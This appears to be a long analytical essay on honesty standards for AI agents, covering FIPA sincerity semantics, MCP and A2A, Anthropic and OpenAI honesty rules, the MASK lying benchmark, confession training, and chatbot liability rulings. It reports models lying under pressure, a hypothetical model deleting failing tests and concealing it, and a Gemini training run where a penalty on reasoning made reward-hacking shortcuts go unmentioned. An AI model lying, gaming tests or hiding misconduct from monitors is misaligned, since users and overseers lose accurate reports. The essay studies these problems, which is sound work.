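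A2A has no equivalent of FIPA's performative. Its task states partly serve the same purpose, since an agent that marks a task as rejected has in effect sent FIPA's *refuse*. But "completed" is the agent's own report, so whoever gave it the task has to inspect the result to find out whether the work is done. The protocol allows extensions, so a group of developers could add speech acts or commitments for their own use, roughly as Singh proposed.

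A2A is also meant to let agents cooperate without revealing their memory, plans or tools. An inspector who has only the protocol's messages therefore cannot see the agents' internal states, as Singh assumed.

A signature on an agent's card shows who issued the card and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the agent can do what the card claims. FIPA's agent directory had a similar gap. Poslad noted that its entries described the services on offer but not the provider's competence or reliability. MCP leaves the client to decide whether to trust such claims. A server can label a tool as read-only, but under the specification the label is only a hint, and clients should not rely on it when the server is untrusted.

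The two protocols leave logging to the parties. If travel-planner's record of a conversation differs from weather-station's, neither protocol provides a neutral copy to settle the disagreement. A marketplace could keep one, and some payment schemes for agents now add signed records of purchases.

### Unnecessary, or not yet needed?

One reading of this history is that sincerity semantics were unnecessary. By 2004 more than 80 projects had used FIPA's specifications, in fields from telecommunications to medical computing. Most developers ignored the formal definitions, and their agents exchanged messages anyway. Two decades later, MCP and A2A were designed without such definitions.

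The other reading is that their absence did no harm while one owner controlled all the agents. Poslad wrote that most models proposed since the mid-1980s had led to systems built by a single developer. Such a developer has no reason to make one agent deceive another, and can inspect the code when a message turns out to be false. FIPA conceded in its newsletter that business use "has not happened so far". The standard had therefore hardly been used where a rule against lying would matter.

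Agentcities, a European project that began in 2001, ran a test network open to agents from many organisations, and close to 150 separate systems joined it. But the participants joined to show that their systems could work together, so they had little to gain from misleading one another. Poslad still considered it unrealistic to assume that agents in electronic commerce would always be sincere.

The second reading fits the record better, because a rule against deception can't be shown to work among agents that have no motive to deceive. FIPA's semantics might still not have helped among rival firms, since it provided no way to test what an agent believed. Firms also have protections that don't depend on a message's formal meaning, such as contracts, reputations and second sources.

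MCP and A2A make the harder case more common because they let a travel firm's agent call a tool that a stranger wrote and runs. A warning not to trust strangers is sensible, and it may be enough when the client can refuse to run a suspicious tool or check the result. It helps less when the client can't easily check, as when travel-planner gets a report of rain from the only station at the harbour and the boat leaves in an hour.

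## Honesty requirements that refer to what a language model believes

MCP and A2A leave sincerity out, but some developers now require it of the language models that write the messages. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave. Its rule on truthfulness, that Claude "only sincerely asserts things it believes to be true", is almost exactly FIPA's sincerity condition.

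```
FIPA:       i may inform j of φ only if B_i φ
Anthropic:  Claude may sincerely assert φ only if B_Claude φ
```

Both rules permit honest mistakes but forbid asserting something the speaker believes is false, even if it turns out to be true. Anthropic's rule is stricter than everyday manners, since it forbids Claude from telling even white lies, such as saying it loves a gift it dislikes. It is narrower than FIPA's because it covers only sincere assertions, so Claude may write a persuasive essay or play a character without believing what it writes.

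OpenAI's equivalent document is the *Model Spec*. The 2025 version's rule against lying covered statements the model knows to be untrue. Read literally, the rule forbids asserting φ while believing ¬φ, but not asserting φ with no view on whether it is true, which Sakama and colleagues call bullshit. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of them is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being "truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about". A model that bluffs about something it has no view on would fall short of that value. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

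These clauses do not specify how to establish what a model believes. FIPA left the same gap. Beliefs are harder to identify in a language model than in weather-station's three-line program, because the model's knowledge is spread over billions of weights and nobody has labelled any of them as a belief.

### Three candidates for belief

Suppose a language model now runs weather-station. It reads the sensor log, opens and closes the greenhouse vents, and answers customers. The model tells travel-planner that it is raining, and an inspector wants to know whether the model believed this.

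The inspector could open a fresh conversation, show the model the same sensor log and ask about the weather in neutral terms. If the model answers that the weather is dry, the inspector concludes that the report to travel-planner was insincere. By stipulation, a model's answer counts as sincere when nobody has given it a reason to answer otherwise. This method is easy to apply and needs no access to the weights.

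The inspector could instead look at what the model does, as the greenhouse owner did when checking the vents. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that believes Paris is the capital of France. The model will name Paris when asked for the capital, and will give directions to Paris when someone in the south of France wants to get there. Under this approach, the inspector has to stipulate which conduct counts as evidence of belief and what the model is trying to achieve. For example, a station that leaves its vents open in the rain may believe the sky is clear, or its owner may have told it to water the seedlings.

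The remaining candidate is a pattern in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Ren and colleagues used such patterns to make models more honest. They ran the same inputs with instructions to be honest and then to be dishonest, took the difference between the resulting activations, and trained small additions to the network that moved its activations in the honest direction. This raised the honesty score of Meta's Llama-2-7B by 6.6 percentage points and that of the larger Llama-2-13B by 13.1. The method assumes that the difference represents honesty, but it might also represent something else that the instructions change, such as tone. Even if moving activations in this direction makes a model more honest, the direction does not show an inspector whether the model believes it is raining.

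Any of these definitions gives a developer a way to decide what a model believes, which FIPA did not offer. But they can give conflicting results. If a model reports rain and has just closed the vents, but says in a neutral conversation that the weather is dry, the verdict depends on the definition. An inspector who judges belief by the model's answers will call the report a lie, while one who judges it by the model's actions will call the report sincere.

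### How MASK separates lies from errors

MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) is the most developed attempt to apply the first two definitions on a large scale. Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when nobody is pressing it to deceive, provided that answer agrees with its answers to related questions. They collected 1,500 examples, published 1,000, and withheld 500 to detect models tuned to the public ones.

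Each example concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). People wrote the pressure prompts by hand, creating situations where a false statement would serve some purpose but not telling the model outright to lie. One might cast the model as press officer for an agency that wants to announce it has nearly ended poverty, then have a journalist ask for the poverty rate. In other examples, the model has to stand by a falsehood it has already told, continue a draft that contains one, invent statistics or produce disinformation. The team avoided prompts that offered new evidence, because these might change what the model believes rather than lead it to misstate that belief.

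The test then prompts the same model about the proposition three times in neutral terms, and adds two indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions. Another language model, the judge, reads every response and extracts any position it takes on the proposition. A program then compares the positions. The possible results for the poverty example, where the true answer is "above 5%", are as follows.

| Answers to neutral questions | Statement under pressure | Belief | Statement |
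|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Accurate | Honest |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Accurate | Lie |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | Inaccurate | Honest |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | Inaccurate | Lie |
| Inconsistent | Either | None | Not scored as a lie |
| Either, consistently | Evades the question | As answered | Not scored as a lie |

The fourth row corresponds to the station that reports rain to spoil a rival's boat trip and turns out to be right. A benchmark that compared statements only with the facts would give the model in this row full marks and penalise the honest but ignorant model in the third row. Ren and colleagues argue that many supposed tests of honesty make this mistake, so models appear to become more honest when they have only learned more facts.

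In some examples, the prompt gives the model private facts, such as a defect in a product, and encourages it to tell the user something else. The team skipped the neutral questions for these examples because the facts are already in the prompt. This adds another stipulation, that a model believes the facts stated in its prompt.

### What the models did

Ren and colleagues tested about 30 models. The table gives percentages for five of them. "Lied in ten runs" is the share of examples on which the model lied at least once when given the same pressure prompt ten times.

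| Model | Honest | Lied | Lied in ten runs | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 42.1 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 63.0 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.8 | 53.5 | 67.4 | 71.6 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 35.8 | 23.0 |

No model was openly honest in even half of the examples. In the cases the table leaves out, the model evaded the question or had no consistent belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

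The second correlation needs careful interpretation because the honesty score is the share of examples on which a model did not lie. The small Llama 3.2 1B scores 86.9 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 73.4, largely because Llama evaded questions or had no stable belief to contradict. When Ren and colleagues left out the examples on which a model had no belief, the correlation was still negative but weaker, and with ten runs per prompt it disappeared. It is safer to conclude that more computing power had not made models honest than that it had made them lie.

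GPT-4o lied on 44.5% of the examples in a single run, but on 63.0% at least once in ten runs. A language model's output is usually partly random, so one honest reply shows little about the next. Wooldridge's definition of conformance requires a program to be sincere in every state it can reach. Ten runs find more breaches of this requirement than one does, but they are still a sample and can miss others.

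These models all date from early 2025 or before, and developers have since replaced them. The figures show that models of that period often contradicted their own neutral answers, but they don't show how often current models do so.

Two checks support the scoring. The team labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic verdict in 86.4% of them. After GPT-4o had answered under pressure, they also took it out of its role and asked whether its previous answer had been truthful. Its replies matched the benchmark's verdict in 83.6% of the cases that the benchmark had scored as clearly honest or as lies. This is good evidence that the test finds something real, but it is not independent evidence of belief, because the reply to the follow-up question is itself another answer given without pressure.

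The recorded contradictions may not all be lies. Ren and colleagues adopt a definition of lying that requires an intention to make somebody believe the statement, but they built that intention into the scenarios and did not check whether the model had it. If a model drafts a misleading press release at a user's request, the draft is deceptive, but it might not be a sincere assertion by the model under Anthropic's rule. The company could still object to the draft as harmful.

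### If the neutral answer is insincere

MASK detects a difference between two answers, so it cannot detect a falsehood that the model tells in both. Suppose a manufacturer trains a model to deny that one of its heaters can overheat. The model has read the accident reports, and it always specifies extra clearance around that heater when it writes safety instructions for fitters. But it says the heater cannot overheat both when asked neutrally and when under pressure to close a sale with a worried customer, so MASK would record it as an honest model with an inaccurate belief.

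This is the same case as the consistent liar, the station that reported rain to everybody while *rain* was 0. The related questions give some protection, because the model may lie about the original proposition but still answer truthfully about the clearance. But they only help if whoever wrote them thought to ask about the clearance, and two indirect questions per proposition leave a lot unexamined.

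The neutral prompt also gives the model a role by opening with "You are a helpful assistant", and the test treats what the model says in that role as its own view. Boella and colleagues had to assume sincerity to infer an agent's own beliefs from its beliefs in a role. MASK assumes sincerity for the helpful assistant but tests it for the press officer. This choice may well be right, since developers train models to act as assistants most of the time.

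Training makes the problem worse. A model rewarded for high MASK scores could learn to tell the truth under pressure, as its developer would hope, but it could score just as well by also giving the convenient falsehood in the neutral conversation. The dishonest MABLE programmer similarly made an agent's beliefs match its lies by planting a belief just before each lie.

### Rewarding a model for admitting what it did

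OpenAI has tried to make the neutral answer more trustworthy. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession on request after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, including unstated ones, reports whether its answer complied with each, and notes anything it was unsure about.

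Joglekar and colleagues rewarded the confession only for its honesty and kept this reward separate from the reward for the main answer. Suppose a model has to make a program pass its tests, and it deletes the failing test. If the grader of the main answer doesn't notice, the model keeps the reward for that answer whatever it confesses, and it earns a higher confession reward by admitting the deletion than by hiding it. The method assumes, as Joglekar and colleagues state, that admitting a fault is an easier way to earn the confession reward than inventing a convincing cover story.

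They tested the model on tasks designed to bring out false claims, broken instructions, cheating and scheming. On average, it broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This low figure is a share of all cases, including those in which the model had nothing to confess. If a model misbehaved in 10% of cases, a 4.4% rate would mean that it failed to confess almost half of its misbehaviour. The model often confessed without special training, and the training modestly improved its honesty.

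Confessions are mostly about conduct, which makes them easier to grade than statements of belief. A grader can check "I deleted the failing test" against a record of the files, but has no similar record for checking "I believed that the answer was correct". A model can also fail to confess because it doesn't realise that it did anything wrong. FIPA's logic excluded this possibility by assuming that agents are always right about their own beliefs, but developers can't assume that about a language model.

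### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of what the model is trying to do. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes what happened at Google when a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning in one training run. A shortcut here is a way of earning credit for a task without properly doing it.

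Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. Meanwhile, features of the solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working.

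If we treat those features as a count of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones would have risen from about 11 to about 46. This rough estimate suggests that silent shortcuts increased fourfold while the visible signs of cheating declined.

The run was small and did not produce any model that Google released. Google compared it with a similar run that hid the reasoning from whatever applied the penalty. In that second run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that the penalty caused the silence in the first run, though two runs cannot show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

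The written reasoning was useful evidence as long as training did not reward the model for changing what it wrote without changing what it did. Once training penalised the words, the model could avoid the penalty by leaving them out. A sincerity test that relies on a model's own statements has the same weakness, and the more directly developers train on the test, the less they can learn from its results. OpenAI's confessions avoid the mistake in Google's run because the model is not penalised for admitting a shortcut, but they still depend on a grader that can recognise a false confession.

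### What has changed since the 1990s

Critics of FIPA argued that nobody had a rule for finding beliefs in a program, that no procedure could check every program, that rival firms would not show one another their code, and that traders would lose too much by being sincere. Language models affect each of these arguments differently.

Access has improved the most, at least for developers. A company that trains a model has its weights and can save the exact text that led to a suspicious message. It can then rerun the model on that text thousands of times, removing the pressure or changing one sentence of the instructions. Singh and Wooldridge wrote about firms that could do none of this to each other's agents. Outsiders can run MASK on a model sold to the public, because it only requires sending prompts. Developers also have conformance tests, which FIPA seems never to have produced. *Introducing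 Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set that OpenAI uses to measure how well its models follow the Model Spec, which includes rules on honesty.

The travel firm gains much less. If a language model runs weather-station, the firm may be able to test the same commercial model, but it doesn't have the operator's instructions, the sensor log or any changes the operator made. Any of these could have caused the false report. Singh's objection about access therefore still holds between rival firms.

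A model that writes a single reply of limited length performs a limited number of calculations and then stops, so Turing's result doesn't prevent anyone from checking what it will do with a given prompt. The mathematical objection is now that there are too many prompts to check. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 possible prompts of only 20 tokens, so developers have to test a sample. Turing's result applies again to a model that works as an agent, with tools, a lasting memory and programs that it writes itself.

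Anthropic has accepted the disadvantage in bargaining that Singh thought traders would refuse. Its exemption for essays and role play does not extend to deceiving the other side in a negotiation. When Claude bargains for someone, Anthropic wants it to be honest with the other party without representing that party's interests. If Claude is selling plums for an owner who would take $4, it may ask for $6 without revealing the lower price, but it may not claim that it cannot go below $6. An owner who considers this a handicap can use a different model. Singh's objection to a standard that bound every trader has less force against one supplier's rule.

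There is still no rule for identifying what a language model believes. Researchers now have several ways to attribute beliefs to a program that give measurable results, but a language model has no equivalent of AgentSpeak's belief base, which an inspector can read directly. Developers can search the network, observe the model's behaviour or ask it. When these methods disagree about whether the model believed it was raining, neither Anthropic's clause nor OpenAI's determines which to trust.

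## Honesty requirements that refer to public obligations

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) argues for holding AI systems to truthfulness instead of honesty. One of the main reasons it gives is that people can check whether a statement is true without settling what the system believed. A customer, for example, can find out whether it rained. Evans and colleagues thought researchers might eventually find a good rule for identifying a system's beliefs, but they did not want a standard that depended on finding one.

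### Negligent falsehoods

No system can avoid every error, so Evans and colleagues proposed a standard against *negligent falsehoods*, statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. The standard applies regardless of why the system made the statement.

Suppose weather-station's sensor sticks and the station reports rain on a dry morning. Evaluators first decide whether the report was probably false, using everything they have learned since. They then ask whether an AI system could have noticed at the time. If the sensor log looked normal and the station had no other information, the report was not negligent. The report was negligent if a second station across the harbour was publishing dry readings that most weather systems would have consulted. This standard is more lenient than Singh's truth commitment, which the station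 breaks in both cases. Under the negligence standard, the travel firm would have no claim in the first case.

Evaluators compare the system with similar ones, because a company could otherwise deploy a weak system and use that weakness to excuse the system's falsehoods. Evans and colleagues give the example of a sales system that claims its hats block almost all ultraviolet light when they block only one band. The claim is negligent if almost all similar systems would have given a more accurate answer or answered that they did not know.

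This comparison fails if every hat seller's system makes the same convenient claim. Evans and colleagues therefore suggest that evaluators instead score each statement's accuracy from 0 to 1 and train benchmark systems to predict the scores. A statement breaches the standard only if the evaluators' score and the benchmark's prediction both fall below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, for example, the hat claim is a breach if the evaluators give it 0.1 and the benchmark predicts 0.2. If the benchmark predicts 0.8, because the laboratory test that disproved the claim came later, the claim is false but not negligent.

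The proposal needs certifiers, who test systems before release, and adjudicators, who judge challenged statements. Certifiers must make sure that a company deploys the version they tested, as a laboratory inspecting trading agents would have had to in the 1990s. They also need thousands of test inputs to measure an error rate of one in a thousand. Adjudicators see real conversations, but they need a record of each disputed statement and its context.

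Both institutions would decide what counts as true, and Evans and colleagues accept that political interests could capture them and use them for censorship. They would reduce this risk by letting a system contradict the consensus as long as it expresses suitable uncertainty.

### Who owes the obligation

A language model is poorly suited to be the debtor that a commitment requires, because it has no assets from which to pay compensation and may keep no memory of what it told a customer yesterday. Evans and colleagues would hold the developer responsible for a falsehood if it built a system that does not reliably aim at the truth, and the deployer responsible if the deployer's instructions caused the falsehood. They would blame neither if the system relied on a source it had good reason to believe.

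Courts have since begun to answer the question with ordinary law. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied in time, but Air Canada did not accept applications after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

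Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline was negligent, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. None of these requirements concerns what the chatbot believed, and Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of program the chatbot was. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which it called "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

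German courts have reached similar results. In one case, a clinic's chatbot said the clinic's two managing directors held specialist medical titles they did not have (Eckert, *Liability for AI*, 2026). On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm treated the chatbot's answers as the clinic's own conduct, according to the law firm Härting. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the ruling with the Canadian one because both courts refused to treat the chatbot as a third party.

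Two weeks later LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ruled against Google over AI Overviews, the summaries its search engine writes above the links. When someone searched for a publisher's name with the German word for "scam", the overview began with "Yes" and linked the publisher to dubious firms. The court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. A court can issue such an order without finding fault. Google plans to appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). The Hamm ruling may not be final either, because the court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026).

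A Chinese court reached the opposite result in December 2025. A user named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university campus and received false information. When Liang objected, the chatbot promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and, as City News Service reports, advised Liang to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued for 9,999 yuan and lost. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) explains that the court found that the promise bound neither the chatbot, which cannot legally intend anything, nor its provider, which had not used the chatbot to make such a commitment. The provider was liable for the false information only if it was at fault. The court found no fault because the provider had displayed clear warnings and used the industry's usual measures to improve accuracy. Liang had also shown no actual loss.

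The Canadian and Chinese decisions conflict less than they appear to. Air Canada's chatbot described the airline's refund procedure to a customer who then spent money, while Liang's chatbot invented a new obligation in the middle of an argument. If every such promise bound the provider, users could obtain money by prompting chatbots to promise it. A sensible rule would hold a company to what its chatbot says about the company's business, but require separate authority for new promises.

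The Munich ruling is harder to reconcile with the Chinese one, since Google's overviews also answer questions on almost any subject. The remedies sought explain part of the difference. Liang wanted compensation for a past statement, while the publisher wanted Google to stop repeating one. A legal system can reasonably require proof of fault for compensation without requiring it for an order to stop.

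Legislators could also make autonomous firms owe obligations themselves. In July 2026 Delaware officials presented a plan to give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). A customer's claim against such a firm would be worth no more than the firm's assets. Unless the law also required capital or insurance, a company could make its risky statements through a firm that has no assets.

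### Making assertions checkable

A commitment is of little use to a customer who cannot prove that the debtor broke it. Several mechanisms make a breach easier to prove by attaching an assertion to a record.

| Mechanism | What counts as a breach | Who can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed authorisation to buy | The agent's order goes beyond the signed terms | Anyone with the order and the authorisation |
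| Statement with a source | The source does not support the statement | Any reader who can open the source |
| Promise with a deadline | The deadline passes without performance | The creditor |
| Log of statements | A logged statement is false, or breaks one of the rules above | Anyone with the log and the relevant facts |

Suppose a shop sends an agent to buy plums and signs a record authorizing it to buy up to 50 boxes at no more than $5 each before noon on Friday. The shop signs with a private key, which is a secret number, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the shop issued the record and that nobody has altered it. If the agent orders 60 boxes, comparing the order with the record proves the breach, and nobody has to work out what the shop wanted. If the record instead said "good plums at a fair price", the parties would still have to argue about whether the agent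 had complied.

The shop should not show this record to the seller, who would learn that the buyer can pay $5. A payment company could instead check the order against the limit and tell the seller only that the order is valid. The agent can then prove its authority without revealing its highest price, which avoids the bargaining disadvantage that Singh expected from a sincerity rule.

Evans and colleagues suggest that a company's AI systems could sign their ordinary statements too. A signature on a report of rain would stop the weather station's operator from denying that the report came from its system, but it would not show that the report was true.

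A statement can also be checked against the sources it cites. In the Munich case, none of the pages that Google's overview linked to connected the publisher with the dubious firms. The first was a law firm's warning about another company and did not mention the publisher. Any reader could discover this without knowing how the publisher treated its customers. LG München I held that Google could have compared the overview with the pages without contacting their authors. It also rejected Google's argument that users know they should check, because the overview read as a complete answer and carried no warning that it might be unreliable.

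A study cited in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) found that Google's AI Overviews regularly contain claims their sources do not support. Agreement with a source is a weaker requirement than truth, because a system can accurately repeat a false claim from a page. The page can also change, so the parties need a saved copy.

Logs matter because a language model may give a different answer the next time somebody asks. Moffatt had kept a screenshot, and the publisher had emailed copies of the overviews before the same search produced a text warning readers *not* to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. But a customer can forge a screenshot, and an operator can lose a log that would hurt its case. When Air Canada failed to produce evidence about its fares, the Canadian tribunal assumed that the evidence would not have helped the airline. If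 courts treated missing logs the same way, operators would have a good reason to keep them.

Promises need a log even more than reports do. Evans and colleagues would generally treat a system's broken promise about its own behaviour as a negligent falsehood, unless something unexpected made the promise much harder to keep. A model with no memory between conversations cannot keep a promise to call back on Friday unless its deployer stores the promise and acts on it.

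### Misleading truths

Suppose weather-station's sensor last took a reading at 06:00, when it was dry, and rain began at 07:00. At 08:00 the station tells travel-planner, "The latest reading is dry." The statement is true, but travel-planner will probably conclude that it is not raining. A rule against falsehoods seems to permit this, and a system trained under the rule might become very good at misleading others with true statements.

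Courts and tribunals already answer part of this objection by interpreting statements as listeners would. The tribunal in *Moffatt* asked whether the airline had taken care that its statements were "accurate and not misleading". The Munich court looked for the meaning an unbiased and reasonable audience would find in the words, whatever the speaker intended. Evans and colleagues treat ambiguous statements similarly, weighting each interpretation by how likely listeners are to adopt it. If most customers take "the latest reading" to describe the present weather, evaluators can judge the statement as a false report about the present.

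For subtler cases, Evans and colleagues rely on follow-up questions. Travel-planner could ask the station when it took the reading, or whether a named firm of auditors would judge that the station had misled Travel-planner in the last three minutes. If the auditors have published enough past judgements, the answer to the second question is predictable, and a false "no" is an ordinary negligent falsehood. The station then has to admit the problem, lie outright or refuse to answer, and a refusal would warn Travel-planner that something may be wrong.

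This reply suits software agents better than people. Travel-planner can easily end every conversation with the same question, but a grieving traveller booking a flight will not think to ask it, and someone reading a published summary has nobody to ask.

### Claims that nobody can check

Evaluators cannot determine whether some other statements are true. Evans and colleagues give the example of claims about how common life is in the universe. They would judge the confidence of such a claim instead of its content, so a system may offer a theory about life elsewhere but may not present it as settled.

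That works when the evidence is equally poor for everybody, but not when the system understands a subject better than its evaluators do. If they penalise every claim they cannot verify, users lose the benefit of the system's knowledge, and if they accept such claims, the system can lie freely. Evans and colleagues suggest using trusted AI systems to check untrusted ones, but acknowledge that building systems that are truthful beyond what people can check is a difficult unsolved problem.

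In ordinary trade, a market can put the burden of proof on the seller. A seller who states that nobody sprayed the plums last spring could have to keep the orchard's spraying records and produce them on request. Failing to produce them would then be the breach, which a buyer can detect even when nobody can still find out whether the plums were sprayed. This is a practical version of Singh's commitment to have grounds for an assertion. It does not help with a system's statements about itself, such as "I have no reason to prefer this hotel", because the only records may be the model's own activations.

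### Errors and lies

A truthfulness rule does not distinguish intentional deception from mistakes, although the two need different remedies. If a stuck sensor is causing false reports, replacing it should stop them. If the model has learned to report rain whenever this keeps customers off a rival's boat, a new sensor won't help, and correcting only the reports that customers complain about may teach it to lie where nobody checks. The operator should withdraw the model and find out what in its training or instructions encouraged the lie.

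Singh replied that observers should establish the breach first and investigate its cause afterwards. Evans and colleagues add a way to begin that investigation without a theory of belief. They define an AI system's lie as a falsehood strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. To apply this definition, an inspector examines how the system's statements vary with the facts and with its interests.

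Suppose the station made 20 false reports of rain last year. If they all fell within two weeks when the sensor was stuck, the sensor explains them. If they were spread over the year but all fell on mornings when the rival's boat was due to sail, which is one morning in five, chance is not a credible explanation. The operator may have instructed the model to lie, or training may have produced the habit, but replacing the sensor would not fix either problem.

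However, the method needs a series of falsehoods. Evans and colleagues describe a speaker who is extremely accurate to win trust and then tells one lie when the stakes are high. A single lie would not form a pattern, so an inspector would have to examine the system's reasoning or internal workings and would face all the difficulties of identifying its beliefs.

Some laws still require courts to inquire into states of mind. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google because its chatbot Bard allegedly produced false accusations against him, including of sexual assault. According to Claims Journal, Starbuck alleges that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model, and says he learned this from the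 chatbot. In July 2026 a Delaware judge allowed the case to proceed, declining to dismiss this theory before the parties had exchanged evidence. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses the theory as a novel way to prove actual malice.

The chatbot's account is weak evidence, since a model that invents crimes can also give a false account of how it was programmed. But the state of mind at issue is the company's, and its employees write emails and design documents. Courts have long inferred what people knew from such records. An inquiry into intent is therefore feasible when the suspected deceiver is a person who built or instructed the system. It is much harder when the deception arose in training and no employee wanted it.

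### Evasion and concealment

A truthfulness rule can also lead people and systems to avoid a subject, because that may be the easiest way to comply. The clinic in the Hamm case did this after it received a warning letter. According to the judgment, published by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the clinic told its chatbot to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, and added a filter to suppress that word in the answers. The false claims stopped, but such a filter can also block the true and useful answer that neither doctor is a specialist.

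Warnings are another form of evasion. The Hangzhou court counted the provider's notices in its favour, which gives other providers a reason to attach the same notice to every answer. Readers then can't use the notice to decide which answers to doubt. Evans and colleagues expected competition to limit this, because users would prefer systems that can answer without constant caveats. That pressure is likely to be weaker on a clinic's website, where patients may never learn what the chatbot left out.

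A rule against insincerity gives developers a reason to hide or alter their systems' beliefs. Evans and colleagues anticipated that a developer could build a system too opaque for anyone to determine its beliefs, or one that believes a useful falsehood, perhaps only while it is speaking. A developer could also divide the work among several models, so that the one that talks to customers sincerely repeats what another has made up. These systems would all pass a test of sincerity, but they would breach a rule against negligent falsehoods if a competent system could have recognised the statement as false. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning showed how easily training can remove the signs of misconduct that inspectors look for.

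Evasion damages the evidence less than concealment. A customer who sees a chatbot refuse to answer can ask somebody else, but one who receives a sincere-looking falsehood has no reason to look further. This is a reason for developers to reward truthfulness in training and keep tests of sincerity separate, so that the model does not learn to defeat those tests.

Silence is still a problem for customers who depend on an answer and have nobody else to ask, but they can make answering an obligation. If weather-station's operator has promised to report every reading within ten minutes, a missing report is a breach that travel-planner can detect with a clock.
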